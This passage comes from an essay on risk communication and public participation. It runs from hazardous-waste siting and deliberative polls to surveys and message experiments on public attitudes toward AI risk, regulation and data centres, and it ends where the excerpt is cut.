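Another criticism is that people can know whether electrons are smaller than atoms without knowing anything about the climate. In an Australian study by Sophie Guy and colleagues (2014), individualist values had less influence on belief in climate change among people who knew more about its causes. In a 2018 study of 6,301 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This information brought conservatives'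 and liberals' estimates of that agreement closer together, including among the well educated, though agreeing about what scientists think is only a step towards agreeing about the danger.

A lecture on the evidence probably won't unite a divided town, though none of these studies is a good reason to cancel one. Kahan and colleagues recommend choosing speakers from different cultural groups and presenting solutions that don't threaten any group's values.

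### A waste plant that a town accepted

Another company tried and failed to build a hazardous waste plant in Greensboro about a year and a half before ECOFLO applied to build one there. Residents could not get information from that company or have their worries heard, so they organised against it. ECOFLO's manager, Tom Barbee, consulted residents and got the permit.

The same town judged both plans within a few years, but the way each company treated people may not explain the different results, because the plants may have differed as much as the companies did. ECOFLO's plant had other advantages besides refusing dioxins and radioactive waste. It would mainly serve firms in the area and the state, many of which produced only about 20 drums of waste a month. It would take no cyanide or explosives, and would send elsewhere anything that needed burning.

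Greensboro was also unusually well prepared. In 1979 a federal grant to the League of Women Voters had paid for a local task force on hazardous waste, which ran short courses and built good relations with officials. When ECOFLO arrived, the task force taught neighbourhood leaders the chemistry of waste disposal and let them question Barbee, so they could learn the basics from people who weren't selling anything. Barbee had lived in Greensboro for years and had been going to the task force's meetings since 1979, when he worked for another firm. An outside company could copy his plant tours but not the five years he had spent attending meetings before he needed a permit.

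The National Research Council presented the ECOFLO case in 1989 as an example of good risk communication, but warned that openness will not ease every conflict. Yucca Mountain had none of ECOFLO's advantages. Its waste was radioactive and came from other states, and the project's promoters could not realistically offer Nevadans less toxic material than they already had.

### Comparing 239 cases

Judging how often participation works requires many cases. *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) draws on 239 cases of public involvement in American environmental decisions, ranging from ordinary public hearings to formal negotiations. Beierle and Cayford screened more than 1,800 accounts and kept those that were detailed enough and met their other criteria. Three researchers, working alone or in pairs, scored each case on more than 100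 features, usually as low, medium or high, and discarded scores that rested on the weakest evidence. In a check on about a tenth of the cases, pairs of readers had to agree at least two-thirds of the time.

The table shows how well the cases achieved five goals among the people who took part.

| Goal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating participants | 9% | 15% | 77% |
| Improving the decision | 18% | 14% | 68% |
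| Resolving conflict | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Bringing public values into the decision | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Building trust in the agency | 41% | 14% | 45% |

Participation therefore usually informed people and was least reliable at winning trust. The score for decisions is some evidence against the fear that participants will sacrifice good science to politics, which Beierle examined with the same cases in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*. But the score reflects what the case authors reported about the decision, and few of them could have known how a different decision would have turned out.

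In *Democracy in Practice*, their book on the same cases, Beierle and Cayford found that intensive problem-solving processes were much more likely to succeed than less intensive ones. Fewer than a quarter of public meetings and hearings were highly successful overall, compared with more than 90% of negotiations and mediations, in which a small group meets repeatedly to reach an agreement. In their analysis, the format mattered less than whether the agency responded to what people said, whether participants were motivated and had some control over the process, and whether the discussion was good.

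Small groups scored highly partly because some people were absent. Of 73 consensus-seeking cases that resolved a conflict, 36% did so at least partly because the organisers excluded some groups, dissenters walked out or everyone avoided a difficult issue. Only 15% of negotiations and mediations did much to inform the wider public. Some organisers kept quiet to protect delicate talks.

People left out of a negotiation can still oppose the agreement afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought business, environmental and public interest groups together to write rules for cleaner petrol, and these old opponents reached an agreement. Drivers, who would pay for the change and whom nobody had consulted, were furious. Near Rochester, New York, a state agency chose 11 people, who agreed on a plan to control deer. Opponents won a court order that delayed the plan, and somebody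 left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it.

### How far to believe the comparisons

Officials have little reason to write up a consultation that failed. Beierle and Cayford found some bias towards successful cases, but concluded that it didn't change their main results. That bias would most affect the share of successes. It would distort the comparison between hearings and negotiations only if failures of one kind went unreported more often than failures of the other. This is possible, because hearings are public and negotiations can fail in private.

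Researchers' own views may also bias the evidence. The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) reviewed Beierle and Cayford's work along with many other studies. Its chapter "The Effects of Public Participation" points out that people who like participation are more likely to study it and may judge unfavourable studies more harshly. In case studies, an author who admired a process may also describe the agency as responsive and the result as good, which would make responsiveness look like a cause of success.

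Better-matched comparisons are less favourable to participation. Laura Langbein used answers from 152 participants to compare eight regulations that the EPA had negotiated with interested groups and six that it had written in the usual way. The negotiated rules scored better on 13 of 15 measures, but just as many ended up in court. Another group of studies compared 20 American estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme reported more trust, fairness and agreement, but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The estuaries in the programme may have had harder problems to begin with. As with intentions and radon tests, people's reports about a conflict can improve more than their behaviour.

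In one of the few experiments in this field, Joseph Árvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. Some read that experts had made the decision, and others read that experts and the public had contributed equally. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. People can therefore accept a decision more readily without changing their minds about the danger. An agency might also be tempted by this result to advertise a consultation that had no influence.

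The 2008 review concludes that well-run participation improves the quality of decisions and their legitimacy among the people they affect. The evidence for this is broad but consists mostly of correlations and participants' own judgements, and the review describes the evidence on longer-term effects as limited and mixed.

### Participation and the other aims

In Beierle and Cayford's cases, success at any one of the five goals was positively correlated with success at each of the others, with a median correlation of 0.46. An agency that helps residents understand a plan therefore often also wins their trust and settles the dispute. This suggests that the aims don't have to conflict, though the five goals don't include getting people to change their own behaviour. Success at one goal also may not cause success at the others, since one good manager could produce all five results.

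Participation can also damage trust, because people who come to a meeting often want more than a chance to speak. MacGregor argues that experts can be open, courteous and willing to listen while still making every decision themselves. Such an exchange barely changes the imbalance of power, which may be what residents are angry about.

Sometimes the organiser lacks the power to give participants what they want. The National Academies' *Context*, another chapter of the 2008 review, describes communities that wanted the EPA to clean up ground polluted with petroleum. The law behind the agency's clean-up programme didn't cover petroleum, so the agency resisted, and the communities lost much of their trust in it.

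In other cases the organiser has more freedom than it admits. The US Department of Defense set up boards of residents to discuss cleaning up contaminated military sites but wouldn't let them discuss how the land would be used afterwards. How clean the soil must be depends partly on whether children will play on it or trucks will park on it, so the restriction left the boards unable to answer the cleanup question.

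The 2008 review repeats the 1989 committee's advice to tell people at the start how much they can change. This may keep some people away, but they would have been angrier to learn the limits later. According to FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, the review also says that some agencies use participation to divert the public's energy from open dissent. Residents who suspect this may do better to get a lawyer than to join the committee.

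### Deliberative polls and a pair of Korean reactors

In most of these processes, participants chose to come or represented an organised group. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what a cross-section of the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a random sample, give people balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then survey them again.

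Participants in these polls generally learn a good deal and often change their views, but it is less certain that they move closer together. *DeliberationBench* reports that polarisation can fall significantly on complex policy questions, but less so on issues that are mainly about identity. The 2008 review found that groups were as likely to become more polarised as less, but that they came to agree more on how to rank the options, which can make compromise easier.

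South Korea used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The new president had promised to stop the project, but he agreed to respect the result. At first about 37% of the 471 participants wanted to resume construction, 28% wanted to halt it and the rest were undecided. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% chose to resume and 40.5% to halt. The government resumed construction.

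Among people who had taken a side in the first survey, 57% favoured resuming, so the balance between the two camps barely changed. The undecided later split in about the same proportions. The exercise therefore ended the dispute over these reactors without producing agreement about nuclear power. It could do so because someone with the authority to act had promised to follow the result before he knew what it would be.

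### Public deliberation on AI

A dispute over a local data centre resembles ECOFLO's because both involve neighbours and a plan that the company can change. Deciding how companies should build AI systems involves far more people, and the organisers of several recent exercises have used AI to include more of them.

vTaiwan, a Taiwanese network for public consultation, collected opinions about AI online and then brought people together to discuss the five statements that had divided them most. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that opinions shifted and polarisation fell, but by different amounts for different statements. Only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. That question concerns the role of government more than how AI works, so this is roughly what the research on values would predict.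 Opinions recorded at a workshop also can't show how long a change lasts.

A team mostly from Google DeepMind went further and let AI agents argue on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Each person tried three methods:

- joining the discussion directly, alongside four AI agents that played other citizens
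- telling an agent what they thought and letting it speak for them
- telling a single AI model, which then wrote the budget alone

Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they changed their views more when they did. They rated being represented by an agent above the single model. The agents closed 68% of the gap between the single model and direct discussion on satisfaction, and 82% on fairness.

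These ratings are weak evidence about resolving a conflict, because nobody in the experiment had to face someone who disagreed. The budget was also an experimental task, and participants may be more forgiving about imaginary money. In an earlier version, the agents wrote general policy statements on behalf of simulated citizens. They agreed so quickly that the researchers switched to a budget, where more for one priority means less for another. Human committees can agree just as easily by keeping their wording vague.

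Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among AI agents to see who influenced the outcome. A simulated citizen had more influence over the budget if he told his agent to write longer messages or to cooperate less. The choice of AI model also affected how much influence he had. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could therefore gain an advantage that other participants wouldn't notice.

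Using AI to run a consultation may also change who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality than with human moderators. Their attitudes to AI affected their responses. An AI-assisted consultation about AI could therefore lose many of the people who worry most about the technology, and its organisers might mistake their absence for public enthusiasm.

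Replacing citizens altogether with AI agents works worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave AI agents the survey records of people from the Shin-Kori poll and had them debate the reactors. About 59% of the real participants who took a side ended up in favour of resuming construction. The simulated debates ended with between 31% and 49% in favour, depending on the model, so all of them would have produced a recommendation to abandon the reactors.

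Governments and companies have occasionally acted on what the public said about AI. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 citizens to discuss, in small groups online, what to do about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. That July the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. The frauds were already a national scandal, so the legislature might have passed the law anyway.

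In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans which principles its chatbot should follow, and trained an experimental model on their answers. The following year it added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people's rights, to those for its commercial product, but it didn't adopt the public's list as a whole. The participants had more influence than most people who fill in a questionnaire, but the company still decided which of their answers to use.

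## Who warns the public about AI, what they want, and whom the public trusts

In each of these exercises, members of the public gave their views on AI. Far more often, scientists, companies and campaigners tell the public their own views. They want different things from the public, and some want several at once.

### What the communicators want

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the clearest attempt to inform. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of about 30 countries. It summarises the evidence on AI systems' capabilities, their dangers and ways to manage those dangers, and recommends no policies. But its main readers are officials, so most citizens see only the findings that journalists pick out. It also covers dangers in more detail than benefits, as its title suggests. The National Research Council would call this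 highlighting, a mild technique that can still affect what readers conclude.

AI companies publish a system card with most new models, describing how they tested the model, what went wrong and which safeguards they added. The cards inform specialists, but some run to well over a hundred pages, which few customers will read. They also serve the aim Renn calls legitimation, because a company usually publishes the card when it releases the model, and so defends a decision it has already made.

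California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes part of this disclosure compulsory. When the largest developers release one of their most powerful models, they must publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, but they can redact trade secrets. As with the Superfund law of 1986, a company can comply fully without making anyone better informed.

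A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that developers may need different versions for engineers, regulators and the public. It also recommends describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because the second wording may encourage people to take more risks. This is sensible advice for a developer who wants readers to be careful, but one who only wants to inform them could print both figures.

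Campaigners want to mobilise people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out a strategy for this on behalf of the non-profit Seismic Foundation and two partners. They argue that politicians follow public opinion mainly on issues the public considers important, and that lobbyists have more influence over the rest. Most people favour strong rules for AI but rank it below war, climate change and unemployment. The campaigners therefore hope to create "policy demand" by making people care more about AI.

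Trippenbach and colleagues advise putting mobilising people ahead of informing them. They think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with anything in their lives. They would rather talk about jobs and children, and their own message tests support this choice. They also point to the strong public response to news stories linking a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. They consider these stories useful "regardless of how common they may be", but vivid stories, even true ones, can make people think such deaths are more common than they are.

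The campaign's topic also differs from its full purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules that reduce all the risks of AI, including human extinction, but they would recruit people through worries about work and family. They say so openly in their paper, but someone who signs a petition about jobs probably won't have read it. She might trust the campaign less if she found out later, since Renn and Levine report that audiences dislike a hidden agenda. Campaigners could avoid this by telling people about the wider risks as well.

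Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) want people to trust AI so that they will use it. Their paper for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, is titled *What the UK Thinks About AI: Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption*. In its survey of 3,727 UK adults in the early summer of 2025, 38% named a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using AI, more than named any other barrier.

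Gilbert and Zandermann insist on "justified trust", which is close to O'Neill's view, and say that marketing alone can't produce it. They want the government to test AI in public services, publish the results and improve systems that do harm or bring no benefit. They also want people to understand the realistic risks and have some influence over how institutions use AI. Gilbert and Zandermann want to inform people, earn their trust and involve them in order to speed up adoption of the uses that the two writers consider beneficial.

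These aims could conflict. If people learned more about AI and then chose to use less of it, the programme would achieve the "informed engagement" it calls for but miss the aim stated in its subtitle. Gilbert and Zandermann also advise political leaders to talk about uses that people can relate to, such as quicker medical appointments. Like the campaigners' stories about suicide, these are selected examples, though they favour AI.

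In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to press for a change of policy. The letter also informs the public that some of the people who know the systems best want different rules. It may be more believable than a company's own statement, since employees who call for tighter rules could be risking their jobs or the value of their shares. But readers can't tell from a signature how large the signer thinks the danger is.

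### Why AI risk is hard to communicate

Someone writing about human extinction from AI has no figures like those in the screening booklets. There are counts of smaller harms, such as frauds that use AI, and tests of AI systems provide some evidence about larger ones, but neither gives a rate for extinction. Judgements about the risks can also change quickly. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of national security leaders in which many said they had revised their predictions within the past few months. In the same survey, 61% thought the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the most they would accept for pushing ahead to keep America's lead.

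Without a rate, readers can't compare the danger with others or work out how much to give up to avoid it. They also can't judge developers by their record of preventing catastrophes. And people who disagree about the size of the danger can't settle the matter by looking up the rate.

Experts disagree widely too. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. A journalist who quotes only one researcher can make the danger sound negligible or overwhelming. Quoting the whole range is more honest, but it leaves readers to decide which experts to believe. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues are a poor guide to how readers would react to such a range, because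 the experiments tested ranges around a single official figure.

Individuals can also do little to protect themselves from uncontrollable AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use, as popularity starts to wane* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because they were concerned about privacy and security. Limiting use may protect their data, but it won't stop a company from building a system that nobody can control. In the same survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

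People can do more about the risk to their careers. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports another British survey, in which 29% of parents with children aged 11 to 29 had encouraged them to consider a career that AI was less likely to affect. This ability to act may partly explain why campaigners find jobs an easier subject than extinction, as Witte's model would suggest.

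The companies that know most about new AI systems also sell them. The American blood banks had a similar conflict of interest over AIDS and reassured people, but AI companies have sometimes issued warnings. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

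When a company calls its own product dangerous, listeners may suspect it of boasting about the product's power or of seeking rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, even though the warning seems to go against the company's interest. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults about rules that AI companies had proposed for their industry. Only 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves. Another 15% thought both motives counted equally, and a third weren't sure.

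### How worried people are and how much they know

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers two surveys of American adults, one of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both. In the second survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive impact and 35% expected an equal mixture. The negative share was 42% in the first survey, but the difference could be due to chance.

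British opinion is similar. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026, and 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI. Almost half would rather avoid AI-based technologies, though 43% expected to use AI in future.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and found that people saw more danger from AI to society than to themselves. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found the same pattern, but with a smaller gap (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, October 2026).

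| View of AI | For society or the economy | For themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or very risky (Eom and colleagues, US) | 49% | 24% |
| Bad (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, US) | 57% | 49% |
| Worried about job losses (King's College London, UK workers) | 69% | 38% |

Some people may be too optimistic about their own prospects. But if AI destroys one job in ten, a worker can reasonably both worry about the economy and expect to keep her own job. Either way, a warning about harm to society may not make people feel personally at risk, which is one of the conditions for getting them to act.

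The first row of the table also shows how a summary can exaggerate concern. Eom and colleagues write in their summary that 49% of Americans consider AI "very or extremely risky" for society. In their results table, this figure combines the answers "mostly risky" and "very risky", and only 20% chose "very risky".

Surveys measure what people know about AI mostly by asking them to rate their own knowledge. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, 34% of UK adults said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, and 54% said they knew only a little. Eom and colleagues tested knowledge more directly by asking people whether they agreed with statements about hallucination (when an AI system makes something up). Nearly three-quarters recognised that an AI system can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. But only 51% rejected the claim that AI will always tell the truth if the user writes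 a good prompt, and 18% believed it.

These questions are about a fault that most users can see for themselves. Someone could answer them all correctly without knowing why a developer might lose control of a system or how developers test for that. A communicator who wants to inform people about the larger risks would need interviews and a questionnaire like those Morgan and colleagues used for radon.

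### Support for rules

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Verasight found even more support for particular rules. In its survey, 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety test results, 89% supported requiring independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 81% supported letting the federal government block a risky system.

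The Verasight questions made agreement easy. They mentioned no drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower medical research, and they had no "don't know" option, so people had to support or oppose each rule. When the same survey let people say they didn't know enough about a dispute over one model's safety, 56% did. Support for safety tests is probably real and widespread, but a campaign that described their drawbacks might reduce it.

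The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) examines whether support for oversight holds when the wording changes. In its June poll of 1,007 likely voters, most preferred measures for releasing AI safely to a complete ban or no rules. This is useful evidence against the idea that worried voters want to abolish AI. But people often favour a moderate option when it is presented between two extremes, so the result doesn't show how strict a rule voters would accept.

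### Whom people trust

Verasight asked people whether they would trust the US government or Anthropic more, if they had to pick, to judge whether an AI model was safe. The government got 30%, Anthropic got 14%, and 56% had no opinion. Verasight named Anthropic because the company was in a public dispute with the government over the safety of a new model (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). The answers may therefore reflect people's views of that dispute or of the president, and they can't show how people would judge another company.

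People can prefer the government to a company without trusting it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 67% didn't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% didn't trust companies. The government did worse than companies in the Pew survey but better than Anthropic in the Verasight survey. Both results could be correct, because someone may expect officials to regulate badly and still prefer them to a company judging its own product.

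Verasight's question didn't include an independent scientist or inspector among the answer choices, although nearly nine in ten people in the same survey wanted outside evaluators to review powerful systems. People who trusted neither the government nor Anthropic had to choose one of them or say they didn't know enough. A better question would have let them choose someone with no stake in the answer.

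Some of the distrust has little to do with AI. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies, and trust in federal information has fallen on several major issues since 2024. Readers could distrust even a carefully written government leaflet on AI because of what they think about vaccines or elections.

There is less evidence about scientists. Eom and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind but rated the risks of AI about equally. Among people with the most favourable general attitude to science, 37% expected AI to be mostly or very beneficial to society, compared with 18% of those with the least favourable attitude. The two groups' views of the risk hardly differed, at 48% and 53%. Part of the difference over benefits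 is circular, because the measure of attitudes to science includes the belief that science and technology benefit society. But people who view science favourably apparently don't take that as a reason to think AI is safe.

Many AI scientists work for the companies whose products they assess. On BSE, people in Northern Ireland trusted company scientists less than university scientists, but a survey that measures trust in "scientists" as a single group can't show whether the same is true for AI.

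Gilbert and Zandermann hope that trust will lead people to use AI. In their survey, 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who didn't use it. Gilbert and Zandermann describe a spiral in which people who trust AI use it more, and people who use it come to trust it more. The figures could also mean that enthusiasts were the first to sign up. In the June survey by King's College London, young adults were more likely than older people to use AI regularly but thought it had more risks than benefits, which doesn't fit the spiral well.

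OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust aren't necessarily more optimistic. A government that wins more trust therefore can't count on more enthusiasm for AI. Most of these surveys come from two countries, so they may not reflect opinion elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it.

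### One worry and several percentages

According to a figure attributed to the Seismic Foundation, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's own paper, in which Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as "holding steady" at around 60%. To show a fall of that size, pollsters would need to have asked similar samples the same question twice.

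Asking different questions can easily produce a gap that large. The next table includes an older survey of 1,509 US adults from Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*.

| Survey of US adults | Subject of the question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | AI that humans can no longer control or shut down | Very or somewhat concerned | 85% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The same | Very concerned | 46% |
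| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Loss of human oversight in the use of AI | At least somewhat concerned | 85% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | The same | Very or extremely concerned | 58% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Losing control over decisions that affect one's own life | Agree that they worry | 48% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Human extinction because of AI | High risk | 33% |

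The share of people who were at least somewhat concerned did not change between 2025 and 2026, although comparing the 85% from 2025 with the 46% from 2026 would suggest that concern had almost halved. Even the finding of no change is doubtful, because "loss of human oversight" could mean that a bank's computer refuses a loan without a clerk checking the decision, which is much less serious than being unable to shut an AI system down.

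The last row shows that people can worry about losing control without expecting extinction. A third of Americans is still a large share, but in the same poll 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed research on public opinion, mostly from North America and Europe. They warn that results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, whom they ask and when. They also found too few good studies that track opinion over time, so a claim about a two-year fall is especially risky.

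### Data centres and local costs

People's general view of AI hardly changed between Annenberg's two surveys, but opposition to building data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%, and opposition rose among both Democrats and Republicans. Most people took part in both surveys, and their answers show that individuals changed their minds. Opposition in this group rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

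Dislike of AI explains little of this opposition. In the summer survey, heavy users of AI were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%), though they were much less likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country (29% compared with 54%).

A data centre may raise nearby residents' electricity bills, strain their water supply and spoil their views, while most of the people who use it live elsewhere. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs and only 14% expected a good one. But opposition extends beyond people's own neighbourhoods. In the poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own community.

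Tucson, Arizona, had a dispute of this kind in 2025 over Project Blue, a very large planned data centre. Local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept the intended user's name secret. Residents objected to the water and electricity the data centre would need, and in August the city council voted unanimously against annexing the land. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, and the dispute continued.

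ECOFLO's approach in Greensboro might work better. A developer can measure how much water a data centre will use, choose a different cooling system or agree to pay for new power lines, and can discuss all of this before applying for permission. Residents and developers don't have to agree about AI to do any of this. Telling residents about quicker medical appointments or human extinction wouldn't answer their questions about water bills.

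Campaigners who want to slow AI down may see these residents as allies, since AI companies need data centres. But the alliance could be short, because a resident may be satisfied once the developer promises to protect her water supply, while a campaigner who fears extinction would still want to stop construction. If he joined the negotiations without disclosing that aim, he would make an agreement harder to reach and give the developer a reason to distrust everyone on the residents' side.

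### Whether the warnings had any effect

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that three years of prominent warnings about extinction failed to mobilise the public. They point out that concern about losing control stayed level and that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction". But King's College London reports that the share of British adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, which someone else could cite as evidence that the warnings worked.

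Neither conclusion follows, because without the warnings concern might have fallen as people got used to chatbots, or risen just as much because of news about jobs. Almost everyone lived through the same news, so there is no group that missed the warnings to compare with the rest. Interviewing the same people twice, as Annenberg did, shows who changed their minds but not why. Asking people which warnings they remember doesn't solve the problem either, because those who already worry about AI are more likely to notice warnings.

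Randomised tests avoid these problems. Verasight ran one on a question about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 64% among the 841 people whose question named the proposal's sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders, and 69% among the 849 whose question mentioned only "a Senator". The difference could be due to chance, but asking only one version of the question would not have shown whether his name mattered.

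## Experiments with messages about AI risk

People who warn about AI disagree over whether to talk about human extinction or about harms already happening, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Since 2024, academics and campaigners have tested both kinds of message on the public.

### The dispute over extinction and present harms

Some critics object that extinction warnings distract people. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered fears of extinction exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks and disinformation, though a committee accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Other critics suspect that talk of distant dangers suits technology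 companies, because it draws attention away from what their products do now.

*Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Experiments on readers can't refute this claim, because it is about what people ought to worry about, but they can show whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias or jobs.

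Trippenbach and colleagues raise the other objection, that extinction warnings don't get people to act. They hope that people who are angry about chatbots' effects on children will demand independent audits and safety tests, which would also reduce the larger risks. They concede that a campaign built on this anger might win only age limits on chatbots and then stop.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours gives nearly the opposite advice. It urges readers who fear a catastrophe to say so candidly to friends, family and colleagues, because people decide which views are sensible partly by listening to those they trust. Both pieces of advice could be right, since a warning that works when it comes from a friend may not work in an advertisement.

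Some campaigners want to use both kinds of warning. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London protest in February 2026 organised by PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI wants to pause development of the most powerful systems, and Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. About 300 people were at the protest at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The marchers' concerns ranged from safety to jobs and art, so the turnout can't show which warning brought them there.

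### Whether extinction stories distract people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

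Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either five headlines with short opening texts or none. The five headlines were all about extinction and similar catastrophes, all about AI's present harms, or all about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

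| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Significance of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

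*Could be due to chance, after adjustment for the number of tests.*

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions, and testing that many would probably produce a few differences by chance. Extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less clear in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale.

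Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated present harms as less significant, though after adjustment the difference only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). But the difference disappeared in the third and largest experiment, and most of the other results are in the opposite direction. I think Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent sign of distraction.

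Their test covers only part of the critics' complaint, however. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring at 8 out of 10, because the ratings are independent. Front-page space and ministers' time are limited, so extinction could still take attention away from bias in the press or in government without changing anyone's ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says the public debate shouldn't be a choice between the two. That may be good advice, but editors can't always follow it because they have to choose a lead story.

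Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two as about equally significant if they happened. People probably don't think a biased hiring system is as bad as the end of humanity. On a scale that stops at 10, participants can't show that they consider one outcome thousands of times worse than another, and some may not have pictured extinction. A communicator who wanted people to understand the danger would need to know which explanation is true.

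Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their main results concern only beliefs about risk. Changing those beliefs is not in itself one of the four aims. It can be a step towards action, and it can happen without people understanding the subject better.

### Asking people which message would move them

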